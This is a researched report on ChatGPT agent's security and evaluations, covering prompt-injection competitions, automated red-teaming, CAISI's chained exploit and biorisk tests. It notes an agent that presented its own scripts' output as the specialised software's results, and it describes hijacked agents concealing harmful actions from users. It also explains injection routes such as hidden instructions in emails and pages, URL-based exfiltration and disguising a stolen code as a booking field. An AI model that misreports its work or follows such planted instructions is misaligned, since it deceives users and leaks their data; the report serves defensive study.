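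Dziemian and colleagues later ran a large public competition to attack 13 models from nine developers, including GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 but not ChatGPT agent. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts, of which 8,648 succeeded. In most cases, an attack counted as successful only if the model carried out a specific harmful action and left no sign of it in its final answer to the user. In the dinner example, the user would receive a normal booking confirmation with no mention of the stolen code.

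People hijacked every model at least once, as CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* also stressed. Attack success rates ranged from 0.5% of attempts for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The average was 3.13% when the model operated a computer through screenshots.

These percentages are not directly comparable with the agent's much higher failure rates on data theft (22% and 33%), because the competition counted every attempt, including beginners' first tries and rough drafts. Claude Opus 4.5 failed in 0.5% of attempts, but at least one attack worked against it in 13 of 37 scenarios (35%). The conditions also favoured attackers more than real life does, because participants could see the conversation so far and knew exactly which action they had to trigger. The researchers warned against reading the rates as measures of security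 in deployed products.

An earlier competition, in March and April 2025, took place closer to the agent's release. *Every leading AI agent failed at least one security test*, published by The Decoder, reported that participants broke all 22 models. Attacks hidden in sources such as websites and emails worked 27.1% of the time, compared with 5.7% for attacks typed directly to the model. The agent's vulnerability to data theft was therefore not unusual for its generation.

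OpenAI automated much of its own testing. It trained a model called GPT-Red to write injections by having it repeatedly attack models that tried to resist. OpenAI reports that in a copy of the competition's environment, GPT-Red found a successful attack on GPT-5.1 in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for human red teamers. GPT-Red also got an AI-run vending machine in OpenAI's office to offer an item worth more than $100 for 50 cents.

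In August 2026 OpenAI added GPT-Red's results to its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026). Attacks through tools and outside content succeeded on average 3.77% of the time against Sol, the largest of the three GPT-5.6 models, 3.32% against Terra and 2.94% against Luna, the smallest. Attacks typed directly by a user succeeded against Sol about 0.05% of the time. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026), which reported these figures, pointed out that they are not the probability of a breach in a real product. OpenAI had also used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6, so the models were tested against an attacker they had been trained to resist.

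OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reports further improvement in the next generation. Resistance to indirect attacks rose from 96.23% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 99.79% for Astra, so failures fell by a factor of about 18. OpenAI again trained the model against GPT-Red. Gray Swan's benchmark is a better check because an outside company built it from attacks in its public competitions. On that benchmark, attackers allowed 15 attempts succeeded in 8.5% of scenarios against Astra and 27.0% against Sol.

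| Test | Source of the attacks | What the percentage counts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT agent, data it must fetch (July 2025) | Scenarios from red teaming | Attacks that worked | 33% |
| Public competition (published March 2026) | 464 participants | Successes among all attempts, including drafts | 0.5% to 8.5%, by model |
| GPT-Red on GPT-5.6 (August 2026) | An automated attacker | Successes per query to the model | 2.94% to 3.77%, by model |
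| Gray Swan benchmark on GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | 1,810 selected competition attacks | At least one success in 15 attempts | 8.5% |

The table's failure rates of 33%, about 3% and 8.5% don't show a trend, because the tests used different attacks, gave attackers different numbers of tries and covered different work. The 2025 figure is for a visual browser, while the later tests mix browsing with coding and other tools.

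Even the order of the models' resistance varies between tests. Against GPT-Red, Luna was the most resistant GPT-5.6 model and Sol the least. On a Gray Swan benchmark quoted in Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026), the order was reversed, and attackers succeeded within 15 attempts 20.0% of the time against Sol and 43.9% against Luna. OpenAI reported a higher rate for Sol, 27.0%, on Gray Swan's benchmark with the same number of attempts. Different selections of attacks might explain the difference between the two Sol figures.

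Comparisons within a single test are safer, and they show progress. OpenAI reported that resistance on its search and function-calling test rose from 42.3% for GPT-5.1 to 91.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Inserting text that imitates the model's own reasoning worked more than 95% of the time against GPT-5.1 when GPT-Red used it, and less than 10% of the time against Sol. The Gray Swan figure for 15 attempts fell to 2.0% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, from 5.5% for its predecessor. According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, Anthropic found no successful attack on Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios. Of these results, this is the most comparable to the 2025 visual tests.

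In December 2025, OpenAI wrote that prompt injection was "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'" and compared it to scams, as Fortune (2025) reported. Running the July 2025 attacks on a current model would allow a direct comparison with ChatGPT agent. The model would probably score close to 100%, but much of the gain might come from training on old attacks, and the result would reveal little about how well it resists attacks invented since.

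## How did the findings shape the agent's access to users' accounts and data?

OpenAI launched ChatGPT agent with several limits on what it could read, send and do. The company wrote that red teaming had informed its protections against prompt injection, but it didn't link any limit to a particular finding. At least one limit, watch mode, is older than the agent.

None of the limits on the agent's access fully blocked the theft of the reset code in the dinner example, because the agent had to read the inbox and type into websites to plan the dinner. The remaining defences were the model's training, the monitors and the user's confirmation. The training failed in a third of OpenAI's tests of such attacks.

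### Which step each limit blocked

| Limit at launch | What it made harder for an attacker | What it left open |
|---|---|---|
| Connectors could read but not act | Sending email or changing files through a connector | Reading private data |
| The user had to log in through takeover mode before the agent could act on a site | Acting in accounts the user had never opened to the agent | Acting in accounts where the login was still active |
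| ChatGPT's memory was off | Extracting details from the user's earlier chats | Data in the current task and in connected accounts |
| The terminal could only download images and certain datasets | Uploading stolen data with a program | Sending data through the visual browser |
| Watch mode covered sensitive sites | Working unobserved in an open email or bank account | Reading email through a connector |
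| OpenAI blocked some websites | Using a site on the list | Using any other site |
| OpenAI trained the agent to refuse bank transfers | Moving the user's money | Transfers the agent failed to refuse |

ChatGPT's memory feature carries details from one conversation into another. If a user had told the chatbot about an illness months earlier, an attacker could try to extract that information through an injected instruction. OpenAI turned memory off to prevent this. This did little to protect users who had connected an entire inbox, which usually holds more private information than a chatbot's memory.

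The terminal could make only GET requests, which browsers use to fetch pages and files. This stopped programs from submitting forms or uploading files. But a GET request can still carry data in the web address, which is why OpenAI had not let deep research make up its own addresses. The restriction on what the terminal could download therefore mattered more than the restriction to GET. OpenAI's examples of permitted downloads included official government datasets, which an attacker is unlikely to control. Images are riskier because anyone can host one, and OpenAI didn't specify which servers the terminal could fetch them from.

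Watch mode stayed on for the rest of the task once the agent had opened a sensitive site in the visual browser, such as a logged-in email account. The user still had to be present if the agent then went from Gmail to an attacker's page.

OpenAI said its list of blocked websites applied to both the browser and the connectors. The company used it to keep users away from sites associated with illegal or harmful activity. The list would have done little against prompt injections, because an attacker can register a new domain in minutes or plant a comment on a legitimate site.

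Software enforced the limits on memory, connectors and the terminal, so an attacker couldn't remove them by manipulating the model. Confirmations and refusals depended on the model's training and could fail, and OpenAI tested how often they did.

### How reliably the agent asked and refused

| Test | ChatGPT agent | Operator on GPT-4o | Operator on o3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asked before an action that needed confirmation | 91.0% | 90.8% | 92.1% |
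| Asked before changing permissions, for example on a shared document | 100.0% | No score | No score |
| Asked before sending high-stakes communications | 99.9% | No score | No score |
| Asked before completing a financial transaction | 100.0% | No score | No score |
| Avoided mistakenly sharing sensitive data | 8 of 8 | No score | No score |
| Refused high-stakes financial tasks, such as transfers | 89% | 92% | 98% |
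| Refused forbidden financial tasks, such as gambling | 97.0% | No score | No score |
| Refused tasks that invade someone's privacy | 98.5% | No score | No score |

The 91.0% figure is confirmation recall, which measures how often the agent asked for confirmation when an action required it. OpenAI considered it an underestimate because many of the apparent failures were errors in the evaluation. The figures for critical actions are more reassuring. If OpenAI counted each case once, a score of 99.9% implies a test of more than 600 cases, because a single failure among fewer cases would give a lower score.

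However, stealing a reset code probably falls outside all three critical categories. The agent would type a short code into a web form, which is neither a payment nor a change of permissions and may not look like a high-stakes message. OpenAI also presented these scores as tests of whether the agent makes mistakes. It did not report how often the agent asked for confirmation while following an attacker's instructions, which might include an order not to ask.

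If an agent leaked data in 30% of tasks like the eight that tested for mistaken sharing, it would still have about a 6% chance of passing all eight.

When the user was honest, the confirmation step before financial transactions should have caught many of the high-stakes tasks that the agent failed to refuse. But a thief who had taken over a ChatGPT account with an active bank login would approve the transfer. A refusal would protect the owner in that case, so the decline in refusals since Operator is more worrying than the perfect confirmation score suggests.

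### What the user thinks they are approving

A confirmation stops an attack only if the user can tell that something is wrong. Suppose the attacker's page looks like a booking form with a field labelled "reservation code". The agent enters the reset code from Gmail and asks whether it may submit the reservation. The user wants the reservation, so they click "yes", and the attacker receives the code.

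The user relies mainly on the model for information, and the attacker has just fooled the model. If the model treats the reset code as part of the booking, its permission request will describe a booking. The user could inspect the browser before answering, but would have to notice an unfamiliar address or an out-of-place six-digit number. Someone who reads the request on a phone half an hour after asking the agent to book dinner may well not check the browser.

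A better confirmation would show where the data is going and exactly what the agent is about to send. When OpenAI launched another browsing tool in July 2026, its *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT* told users to check the website and recipient, the details of the item or reservation, any change in price or account, and the proposed action. These checks would help a user spot a false destination, but the list doesn't mention checking which personal data the agent has entered.

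OpenAI published the agent's recall but not its precision, so readers can't tell how often it asks for approval unnecessarily. People who have approved ten harmless requests are likely to read the eleventh less carefully, so an agent that asks about every action could score 100% on recall and still protect its users badly.

Some leaks may not trigger a confirmation. The agent could leak the code just by opening a page whose address contains it, and opening a page hardly looks like an action with consequences. OpenAI did not list a protection against this in the agent's system card, though it noted that its list of defences was incomplete.

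### Did red teaming lead to the restrictions?

OpenAI's only evidence on this question is a sentence in the system card, which says that human red teaming informed the evaluations and mitigations for prompt injection "throughout the product development process". The link to the evaluations is clear, because OpenAI built the three visual-browser tests from scenarios that red teamers had found, but the company explained at most the general purpose of the restrictions. For example, it turned memory off in case an injection tried to extract data from it, but did not report that any tester had done so.

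The system card does not support the much more specific account that VentureBeat published the day after the launch, in which red teamers' discoveries forced OpenAI to add a series of restrictions.

According to VentureBeat, watch mode was a "direct response" to attempts at data theft during testing. But OpenAI's description of watch mode in the card begins "As with Operator", and Operator had been available since January. Testing the agent may have persuaded OpenAI to keep watch mode, but it can't have been the reason for creating it.

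VentureBeat also wrote that OpenAI disabled memory because red teamers had demonstrated attacks that leaked data little by little, but OpenAI reported no such demonstration. The article said the terminal's network access was limited because researchers had exploited "command execution vulnerabilities". That explanation fits the restriction poorly, since limiting the terminal to GET requests restricts its internet traffic but does not stop it from running commands.

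VentureBeat listed a "Google Drive Connector Exploitation" attack that forced document leaks, and gave its success rate as "not disclosed". The system card mentions Google Drive only as an example of a service that the agent could access and that might hold sensitive data, and VentureBeat named no other source for the attack. OpenAI deliberately withheld the details of attacks, so this one may still have happened, but neither source establishes that it did.

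The article also presented a two-stage monitor, with recall of 96% and 84%, as part of OpenAI's response to the red team's attacks on the agent. Later in the article, the same figures describe monitors for biological content, so they don't measure how well OpenAI detected the theft of emails or files.

A simpler explanation is that OpenAI carried over controls from its older products and added others because the new combination of tools was obviously risky. OpenAI would not have needed a successful attack to see that a terminal with full internet access could upload a user's files. Red teaming could still have influenced how strict the limits were or which ones OpenAI kept. To show that it did, the company would have to publish the order of events, including the attack, the change and the result of a repeat test.

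### What OpenAI left to users and employers

OpenAI advised users to turn off connectors that a task didn't need. This is sensible, but planning a dinner with friends requires access to both the calendar and the inbox, which are what an attacker wants to reach. On its help page, OpenAI also warned against open-ended requests such as "Check my email and handle everything." With a request that broad, the agent could mistake almost any instruction in an email for part of the task.

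OpenAI advised users to log out of sites when they had finished, because login cookies persisted between tasks. This weakened the protection that takeover mode gave. If a user logged into a shop on Monday, the agent could still have access to it when it encountered a prompt injection during an unrelated task on Thursday. OpenAI had turned memory off so that an attacker could not reach information from old conversations, but it let account access carry over for convenience. Users could delete all browsing data and end every session with one click in the settings, but they had to remember to do so.

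The agent's screenshots could also be sensitive. OpenAI kept them until the user deleted the conversation, and then took up to 90 days to remove them from its systems. A limited number of authorised staff and contractors could view them for purposes such as investigating abuse.

Employers had more control. On the Enterprise plan, agent mode was off until the company's workspace owner turned it on, and the owner could restrict it to certain roles and connectors. From 4 September 2025, about four weeks after these customers gained access, owners could also ask OpenAI to block specific websites, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu release notes*.

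Agent mode also could not use synced data, the copies of company files that ChatGPT indexes in advance to search them quickly. But if the company had enabled the ordinary Google Drive connector, the agent could still reach the same files through it.

The most serious gap for employers was in the logs. A company could export the text of conversations involving the agent, but not the actions the agent took, such as using the virtual computer or sending requests to connected services. If an attacker stole a reset code, an investigator might see the user's request to book dinner and the booking confirmation, but no record of the agent opening Gmail or visiting the attacker's site.

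OpenAI has since narrowed this gap by logging every call that ChatGPT makes to a connected app, which would include the request to Gmail. These logs would not necessarily show where the code went, because a click in a browser is not an app call.

### Which limits survived

OpenAI wrote in July 2025 that it might revisit watch mode, the terminal limits and the ban on memory. It listed only the launch and the extension to Enterprise and Edu in the agent's release notes, so there is no public record that it relaxed any of these restrictions before withdrawing the agent. OpenAI made the larger changes in ChatGPT's connectors and in ChatGPT Work, the agent's successor.

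| Limit on ChatGPT agent in 2025 | ChatGPT and ChatGPT Work by late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Connectors could only read | Relaxed: many can also act |
| Login through takeover mode | Replaced by a secure sign-in form |
| Memory off | No published rule for Work |
| Terminal limited to certain downloads | Apparently relaxed: Work's code environment has internet access |
| Watch mode on sensitive sites | Apparently dropped: tasks continue after the user leaves |
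| Confirmation before important actions | Kept, with more settings |
| Blocked websites | Kept, with permission for each new site |
| Bank transfers refused | No published rule for transfers; payments need confirmation |
| Off by default for Enterprise | Reversed: on by default since 23 July 2026 |

In October 2025 OpenAI let companies build connectors that could take actions as well as read data. It renamed connectors "apps" that December. On 13 March 2026 it added such actions to its Google and Microsoft apps, so that ChatGPT could draft emails, create documents and arrange meetings. For Enterprise and Edu customers, these actions stayed off until an administrator enabled them.

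Because apps could now do more by themselves, OpenAI introduced a default setting in June 2026 under which ChatGPT read from apps automatically but asked before actions that might expose sensitive information, have a meaningful effect elsewhere or be hard to undo. Users or administrators could choose stricter settings, and for some apps OpenAI also offered "Allow all actions". Under the default, ChatGPT could still read a reset code in Gmail without asking. It would ask before sending the code if the system recognised that doing so would expose sensitive information.

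### Lockdown Mode

OpenAI also created Lockdown Mode, an option far stricter than the agent's original limits. *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) announced it in February for organisations, intended for people such as executives and security teams, and OpenAI extended it to personal accounts in June. In Lockdown Mode, ChatGPT browses only stored copies of web pages, so its browsing sends no live requests to outside servers. It also cannot fetch images from the web, one of the two kinds of download that OpenAI had allowed the agent's terminal.

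Lockdown Mode is meant to block the last step of an injection attack, in which the data leaves. It does not try to keep injections out, so a malicious comment can still appear in a stored page and make ChatGPT give a wrong answer. Blocking the last step is a stronger approach than training the model to resist, because it still works after an injection has succeeded. It also made OpenAI's old ban on memory less important, and OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode* explains that the setting leaves memory unchanged.

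Lockdown Mode has a major drawback, which is that it turns agent mode off altogether. An agent needs to contact outside websites to do tasks such as booking a table. OpenAI had therefore not found a way to give the 2025 agent its full abilities together with a firm guarantee against data theft. Even Lockdown Mode does not guarantee complete protection. In organisations, it does not automatically disable every app, and OpenAI advises administrators not to enable actions whose results an attacker might be able to see.

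In December 2026 the help page still listed agent mode among the features that Lockdown Mode disables, although OpenAI had withdrawn the agent months earlier. The page did not name ChatGPT Work.

### ChatGPT Work and its browser

ChatGPT Work started with less access to websites than the agent had at its launch a year earlier. Its cloud browser, which runs on a remote computer as the agent's did, could open only public pages and could not accept passwords or complete payments. In the forum thread that Bradleycooper started, one subscriber said that Work still would not continue after the subscriber logged into a test site by hand in the cloud browser.

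That restriction lasted less than seven weeks. On 25 August 2026 OpenAI added a form that sends the user's username and password straight to the remote browser without showing them to the model. This resembles takeover mode, except that a second model checks each sign-in request for signs of phishing before the user sees it. The later version of OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT* also describes a new default under which ChatGPT asks permission before it visits a new website. In the dinner example, this might give the user a chance to notice the attacker's address before the agent sends anything. Users can instead let ChatGPT review addresses itself, or allow every site, which OpenAI advises against.

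The old problem with cookies remains. Notebookcheck, a technology news site, pointed out that the signed-in session stays on OpenAI's computer after the task.

Supervision has changed more. OpenAI advertises that users of the cloud browser can close their computer while a task continues, including on sites where they have signed in. ChatGPT stops when it needs information, a login or a confirmation, but the help page describes no equivalent of watch mode. Users therefore have fewer chances to notice an attack in progress, and stopping one depends more on the confirmations.

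The terminal limits also appear to have been removed. Chico State's *ChatGPT Work*, a guide for students and staff at the California university, describes a code environment that has internet access and keeps files between sessions. The guide does not specify which sites the environment can reach, so it is unclear how much less restricted it is than the agent's terminal.

Employers had to turn the agent on, but Work is on by default. They can turn Work off or limit it to certain roles, and OpenAI's *ChatGPT Work and Codex* lists separate controls for browser use and network access.

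Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI security, called Work "extraordinarily confusing and very powerful" (Willison, 2026). His biggest unanswered question was about safety, according to a summary by news.baeke.info (2026). Work has the same combination of abilities that made the 2025 agent vulnerable, and Willison wrote that OpenAI had not explained how Work sessions defend against prompt injection.

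Since August 2026, Work has been able to start a task automatically when a new message arrives in Gmail. If a user has set up such a task, an attacker may be able to start it by sending an email, whereas someone attacking the 2025 agent had to plant a comment and hope that an agent would read it. App permissions and confirmations still apply to these tasks, and in Enterprise and Edu workspaces an administrator has to enable the feature first.

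## What did US government testers find in the released agent?

After the launch, CAISI found two flaws in the software that enforced several of ChatGPT agent's limits. An attacker who combined them with a prompt injection could have controlled the computer the agent was using and posed as the user on websites where the user had logged in. The attack worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

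CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US agency for measurement and technical standards. CAISI has since changed its name and appears as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence in NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026). Most of what is public about its work on the agent comes from OpenAI's post *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (12 September 2025).

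### From two flaws to a working attack

OpenAI gave CAISI early access to the agent, which helped the team learn how the system was built. The team then attacked the released product. OpenAI dated this collaboration to July and launched the agent on 17 July, so the attacks probably began within two weeks of the launch. OpenAI did not say when CAISI found the flaws or when they were fixed.

The testers included specialists in ordinary cybersecurity and in the security of AI agents. They found two previously unreported vulnerabilities, both traditional software flaws rather than bad decisions by the model. At first CAISI thought attackers couldn't exploit them because of other security measures in the product's design.

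After further analysis, the team bypassed those measures by adding agent hijacking, CAISI's term for a prompt injection that makes an agent take harmful actions. The complete attack also bypassed several of OpenAI's AI-based protections.

CAISI used ChatGPT agent itself to help find the vulnerabilities. OpenAI presented this as an example of AI's usefulness in security testing, but didn't describe what the agent contributed. The agent was no better at hacking than o3 or o4-mini in OpenAI's own tests, so it may have done little more than speed up the experts' work. An attacker with a subscription could have asked for the same kind of help, though the agent might have refused.

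### Why hijacking changed the verdict

OpenAI published no technical description of the flaws, so we can explain only the general logic. Many software flaws are dangerous only if an attacker is already in a position to use them. For example, a broken storeroom lock in an office is a low priority if a guard at the front door keeps strangers out. It becomes urgent if a stranger can mail a letter that persuades an employee to open the storeroom.

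Like that employee, a hijacked agent works inside the system with legitimate access and reads text from strangers as part of its work. It may be able to reach a flaw that no outsider can reach directly.

*Prompt Injection 2.0* (2025), a paper from the same month as the launch, gives another reason why such combinations work. Conventional security filters may let a harmful output through because it comes from a trusted AI system. Defences made for AI, such as a monitor that checks for suspicious instructions, may miss an attack on the underlying software.

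CAISI had already seen how hijacking an agent could lead to ordinary hacking. In its earlier experiments on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, CAISI gave an agent a command line on a simulated user's computer, then planted instructions to download and run a program from an untrusted address. The agent frequently followed them, and whoever wrote the program could then have started a conventional cyberattack from the user's machine. The attack needed no software flaw because the agent had permission to run whatever it downloaded. ChatGPT agent's terminal could download much less, so an attacker would have needed a different method.

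The combined attack would have been much worse than the theft of the reset code in the dinner example. In that example, the attacker has to get the model to carry out each step, and the model may refuse or ask the user for confirmation. An attacker who controls the computer directly might not need the model's cooperation, and then the model's training would not protect the user. The attacker could also have reached accounts unrelated to the dinner if the user was still logged in to them.

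According to OpenAI, the attack required a sophisticated attacker and "certain circumstances", which the company did not specify. The attacker could control only the computer systems the agent could access during that session, normally a remote virtual machine rather than the user's own laptop.

### What a 50% success rate means

OpenAI reported a success rate of "approximately 50%" but not the number of attempts. If CAISI succeeded in 5 of 10 attempts, the true rate could plausibly be from about 19% to 81%. With 50 successes in 100 attempts, the range would be about 40% to 60%.

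Before launch, the model had failed against 33% of attacks that told it to fetch private data. That figure is an average over many attacks on the model alone, whereas CAISI's figure describes one attack that experts had built for this product, so the two figures don't show that the product was less secure than the model.

The monitors and other defences did not push the real failure rate well below the model's own against CAISI's attack, though a reader of the system card might have expected them to. The pre-launch scores were therefore not an upper limit on the risk, and they could not have revealed the two vulnerabilities.

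### Which facts rest on OpenAI's word

On 25 September 2025, NIST published its own notice, *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation*. It confirmed that CAISI had worked with both companies to identify security issues and that "concrete security improvements" had followed. It referred readers to the companies' posts for details.

The notice did not name ChatGPT agent. OpenAI's account is the only source for the number of vulnerabilities, what an attacker could have done with them, the success rate, the speed of the repair and the use of the agent as a helper. These details are probably right, because a government agency is unlikely to direct the public to a description of its own work that it knows is false. OpenAI's omissions are harder to judge. It did not report whether it had looked for signs that someone else had used the flaws first, or whether CAISI repeated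 the attack after the repair.

Press coverage adds no independent confirmation. CyberScoop's *Top AI companies have spent months working with US, UK governments* drew on OpenAI's post but reported that OpenAI's engineers had thought the flaws unexploitable. According to OpenAI, CAISI, which found the flaws, had thought so. CyberScoop's change makes it appear that the company dismissed a real danger, rather than that the testers misjudged what they had found. OpenAI's version is the better evidence, since the article cites no other source for this detail.

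It is also unclear how freely CAISI could have published more. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) says the company reviews and approves publications by its third-party assessors to protect confidential information and check facts. It lists OpenAI's work with CAISI separately, so those terms may not apply to the government.

OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (May 2026) later recommended that evaluation reports describe the system and safeguards tested, the number of attempts, and the testers' time and budget, subject to security concerns. OpenAI's own account of CAISI's attack contains almost none of this information. Some of it, such as the number of attempts, would have been safe to publish once the flaws were fixed.

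### How two good reviews can pass a bad system

Suppose one team reviews the agent's software and another reviews the model. The software team finds a flaw but gives it low priority because no outsider can reach it, assuming that an attacker won't hijack the agent. The model team finds that an injection sometimes works, but reasons that the software limits what a hijacked agent can do. Each team has relied on the part it did not examine.

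The product could be unsafe even if both reports are accurate, because the danger comes from one failure making the other worse. Adding up their results wouldn't reveal this danger.

CAISI's team had both kinds of expertise and still dismissed the flaws at first. Two separate teams, each with its own report to finish, might never have reconsidered them.

A better test would start by checking whether a hijacked agent could reach software flaws that reviewers have dismissed as unreachable. The testers could assume that the hijack succeeds, so they wouldn't need to invent a new injection for every flaw. For the flaws the agent could reach, they would then attempt the whole attack with all defences running. OpenAI has since endorsed the last step, writing that tests of safeguards against expert misuse should use the "strongest credible end-to-end attack strategy under a defined budget". The company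 also warned that too large a budget can make a problem look more likely or more severe than it is.

Separate tests are still useful because they are cheaper and easier to repeat for each new version, and they show which part failed. Large competitions share these strengths and the same limitation. In the one that CAISI helped to analyse, participants attacked models rather than searching for software flaws in any one company's product.

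CAISI also separated software risks from model risks when it asked companies and researchers for advice on securing agents in January 2026. Its *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) set aside risks that agents share with other software, such as flaws in login systems, to concentrate on those that come from the model. This is a reasonable way to keep a questionnaire short, but the attack on ChatGPT agent needed flaws in both the software and the model. NIST's *CAISI Issues Request for Information About Securing AI Agent Systems* fits the case better because it describes risks that arise from "combining AI model outputs with the functionality of software systems".

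*Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information* (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026) reported wide agreement among respondents that the basic principles of cybersecurity still apply to agents but need adapting.

### Was the testing before launch insufficient?

OpenAI released a product that a skilled attacker could have taken over. It is less clear whether the company should have found the flaws earlier.

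The best argument that the flaws should have been found before the launch is that CAISI already had access by then. The system card describes CAISI's early work only as testing biological safeguards. The September post adds that the security team had learned about the architecture through early access. Neither account mentions a search for software vulnerabilities before 17 July. If the prototypes already contained the flaws, OpenAI may have missed a chance to have CAISI find them before customers were exposed.

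The cybersecurity organisations that attacked the agent before launch worked on prompt injection, but OpenAI probably reviewed the software as well. In answers published through the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, the company said that changes to infrastructure or application code may lead to red-team assessments. It has not said publicly whether anyone tested the agent's software and model together before launch.

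However, no amount of testing can find every flaw. In *Agent Security RFI*, its reply to CAISI's request, the think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS) contrasted agents with traditional software, which "executes predefined instructions". Testers cannot try every page an agent might read, let alone every combination of page and software flaw. OpenAI stressed how much innovation the attack had required. The company has an interest in describing it that way, but CAISI's own early misjudgement suggests that the attack was hard to spot.

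The evidence therefore supports a narrow criticism of how OpenAI designed its tests, or at least of what it reported about them. The published tests could not have detected this kind of failure, and OpenAI gave no sign in the system card that it had looked for it. More injection tests of the same kind would not have fixed this.

### Does continuing outside testing work?

CAISI found a serious problem and reported it immediately, and OpenAI repaired it quickly. Other outsiders have had similar successes. The security firm Radware found the Gmail leak in deep research, and OpenAI fixed that too, The Record reported. In June 2026 another firm, Zenity, reported a flaw in ChatGPT's workspace agents. OpenAI fixed it four days later, according to SecurityWeek's Townsend. CyberScoop reported that government testers found a jailbreak so serious that Anthropic rebuilt its safeguards instead of patching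 them.

Outsiders found real flaws in these cases, but we can't tell from them what share of all flaws outsiders find, because a vulnerability that only a criminal discovers may never appear in a company's post. Customers are also exposed to any flaw found after release until it is fixed. For the flaws CAISI found, that exposure could have lasted a few days or, since OpenAI published its account on 12 September, as long as eight weeks.

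A quick software fix can stop a particular chain of attacks by breaking one link. But programmers can't remove a model's susceptibility to hijacking in the same way, so the next software flaw could make a new chain possible. An agent whose developer keeps changing it therefore needs repeated testing rather than a single inspection after launch.

CAISI's role has grown since then. In May 2026 it announced testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI, and Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reported that it had renegotiated its agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. The new agreements provide for evaluations before release. CAISI also had access to ChatGPT agent before release, but the result depended on whether its security specialists were assigned to attack the whole product.

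## What did biology experts find the agent could do?

When experts tested ChatGPT agent without its refusals, it beat o3 at finding and combining scientific information scattered across many publications. It did about as well as o3 on questions that searching could not answer. It was less reliable at operating specialised biology software, and in one exercise it presented the output of its own scripts as the software's results.

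OpenAI gave the agent four sets of written questions and had three groups of outside experts try it on harder tasks. Most of these tests used the helpful-only version, so they show what a user might get from the agent after bypassing its refusals. OpenAI did not report any laboratory tests of the agent's advice.

| Test | Helpful-only version? | Browsing on? | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-form biorisk questions | Not specified | Yes | Above 20% in every category |
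| 350 virology troubleshooting questions | Yes | Yes | No gain over earlier models, but above the human average of 40% |
| ProtocolQA, 108 questions | Yes | Yes | Highest of the models, but below the median expert's 42% |
| Tacit knowledge questions | Not specified | Apparently run both ways | Below the expert consensus of 80% |
| SecureBio's assessment | Yes | Yes | About level with o3, but better when a task needed many sources |
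| Signature Science's assessment | A version without safeguards | Not specified | No significant help in designing novel threats |
| Seven experts' assessment | Yes | Yes, judging by the tasks | Average task success of about 7.7 out of 10 |

### Four sets of questions

The 350 virology questions came from SecureBio, and OpenAI kept them out of its models' training. They test whether a model can work out what went wrong in a laboratory experiment, sometimes using a picture. ChatGPT agent could search the web but scored no higher than earlier models. This is only mildly reassuring, because even GPT-4o, from the year before, beat the human average. *ChatGPT Agent evals and safeguards* reported that o3 had already outperformed 94% of expert virologists on questions in their own specialties.

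ProtocolQA tests a similar skill on common laboratory procedures. The research organisation FutureHouse wrote it as a multiple-choice test, and OpenAI converted 108 of its questions to short answer, which is harder because the model has no options. Each question gives a published procedure with a serious error added and describes the failed result, and the model has to explain how to fix the procedure. OpenAI also gave the test to 19 scientists with PhDs and more than a year of laboratory experience. The agent scored higher than the other models but lower than the median scientist, who scored 42%.

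The agent scored below 54%, the second human score OpenAI published for ProtocolQA. OpenAI called this the experts' consensus score in 2025, but in the GPT-6 Astra system card it described it as the score of an expert at the 80th percentile.

Tacit knowledge is what people in a field know but rarely write down. OpenAI created multiple-choice questions about it with Gryphon Scientific, a company that had worked with dangerous pathogens for national security. Some answers were known only to people familiar with the right researchers or papers, and others only to people who had tried the procedure. Browsing raised scores somewhat, but no model reached the experts' score of 80%.

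That 80% is a high bar because OpenAI calculated it from the experts' most common answer to each question. A group's most common answers usually beat those of most of its members, since individual mistakes tend to cancel out. An expert at the 80th percentile scored 63%, and every model in the comparison scored higher. The 63% is the more relevant comparison for someone who wants to replace one knowledgeable adviser.

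The long-form questions cover five stages of creating a biological threat, from first idea to release. An older OpenAI model graded the answers against detailed rubrics, after OpenAI checked the model's grading against an expert's. ChatGPT agent and o3 with browsing both scored above 20% at every stage. OpenAI offered no human score for comparison, so it is hard to know how worrying 20% is.

All four sets measure knowledge. Even if a model's explanation of how to fix an experiment is correct, the user still has to carry out the fix by hand.

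### SecureBio's assessment

Eight members of SecureBio used the helpful-only agent through the ordinary ChatGPT website. To test whether it could answer questions that o3 could not, they chose questions that o3 had answered correctly in no more than 3 of 10 runs. As a control, they added questions that o3 reliably got right. At least one human expert had answered each question correctly.

On SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test, the agent did no better than o3. It answered the 10 control questions but failed the 15 hard ones.

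The agent did better on World-Class Biology, a benchmark of knowledge that only a few specialists have. SecureBio picked ten of its questions that depended mainly on a thorough literature search. The model might have to find the answer in a single publication, for example, or assemble it from several. The agent got 4 of the 10 right, while o3 averaged 1.5 over ten runs.

The agent answered four of the ten questions correctly. Ten questions is a small sample, but luck is an unlikely explanation. With o3's average 15% chance of answering each question correctly, the agent would have got four or more right only about 5% of the time. However, the comparison favours the agent, because SecureBio chose questions that o3 usually missed and that rewarded searching. The result is good evidence that the agent was better at difficult searches, but not that it knew more biology.

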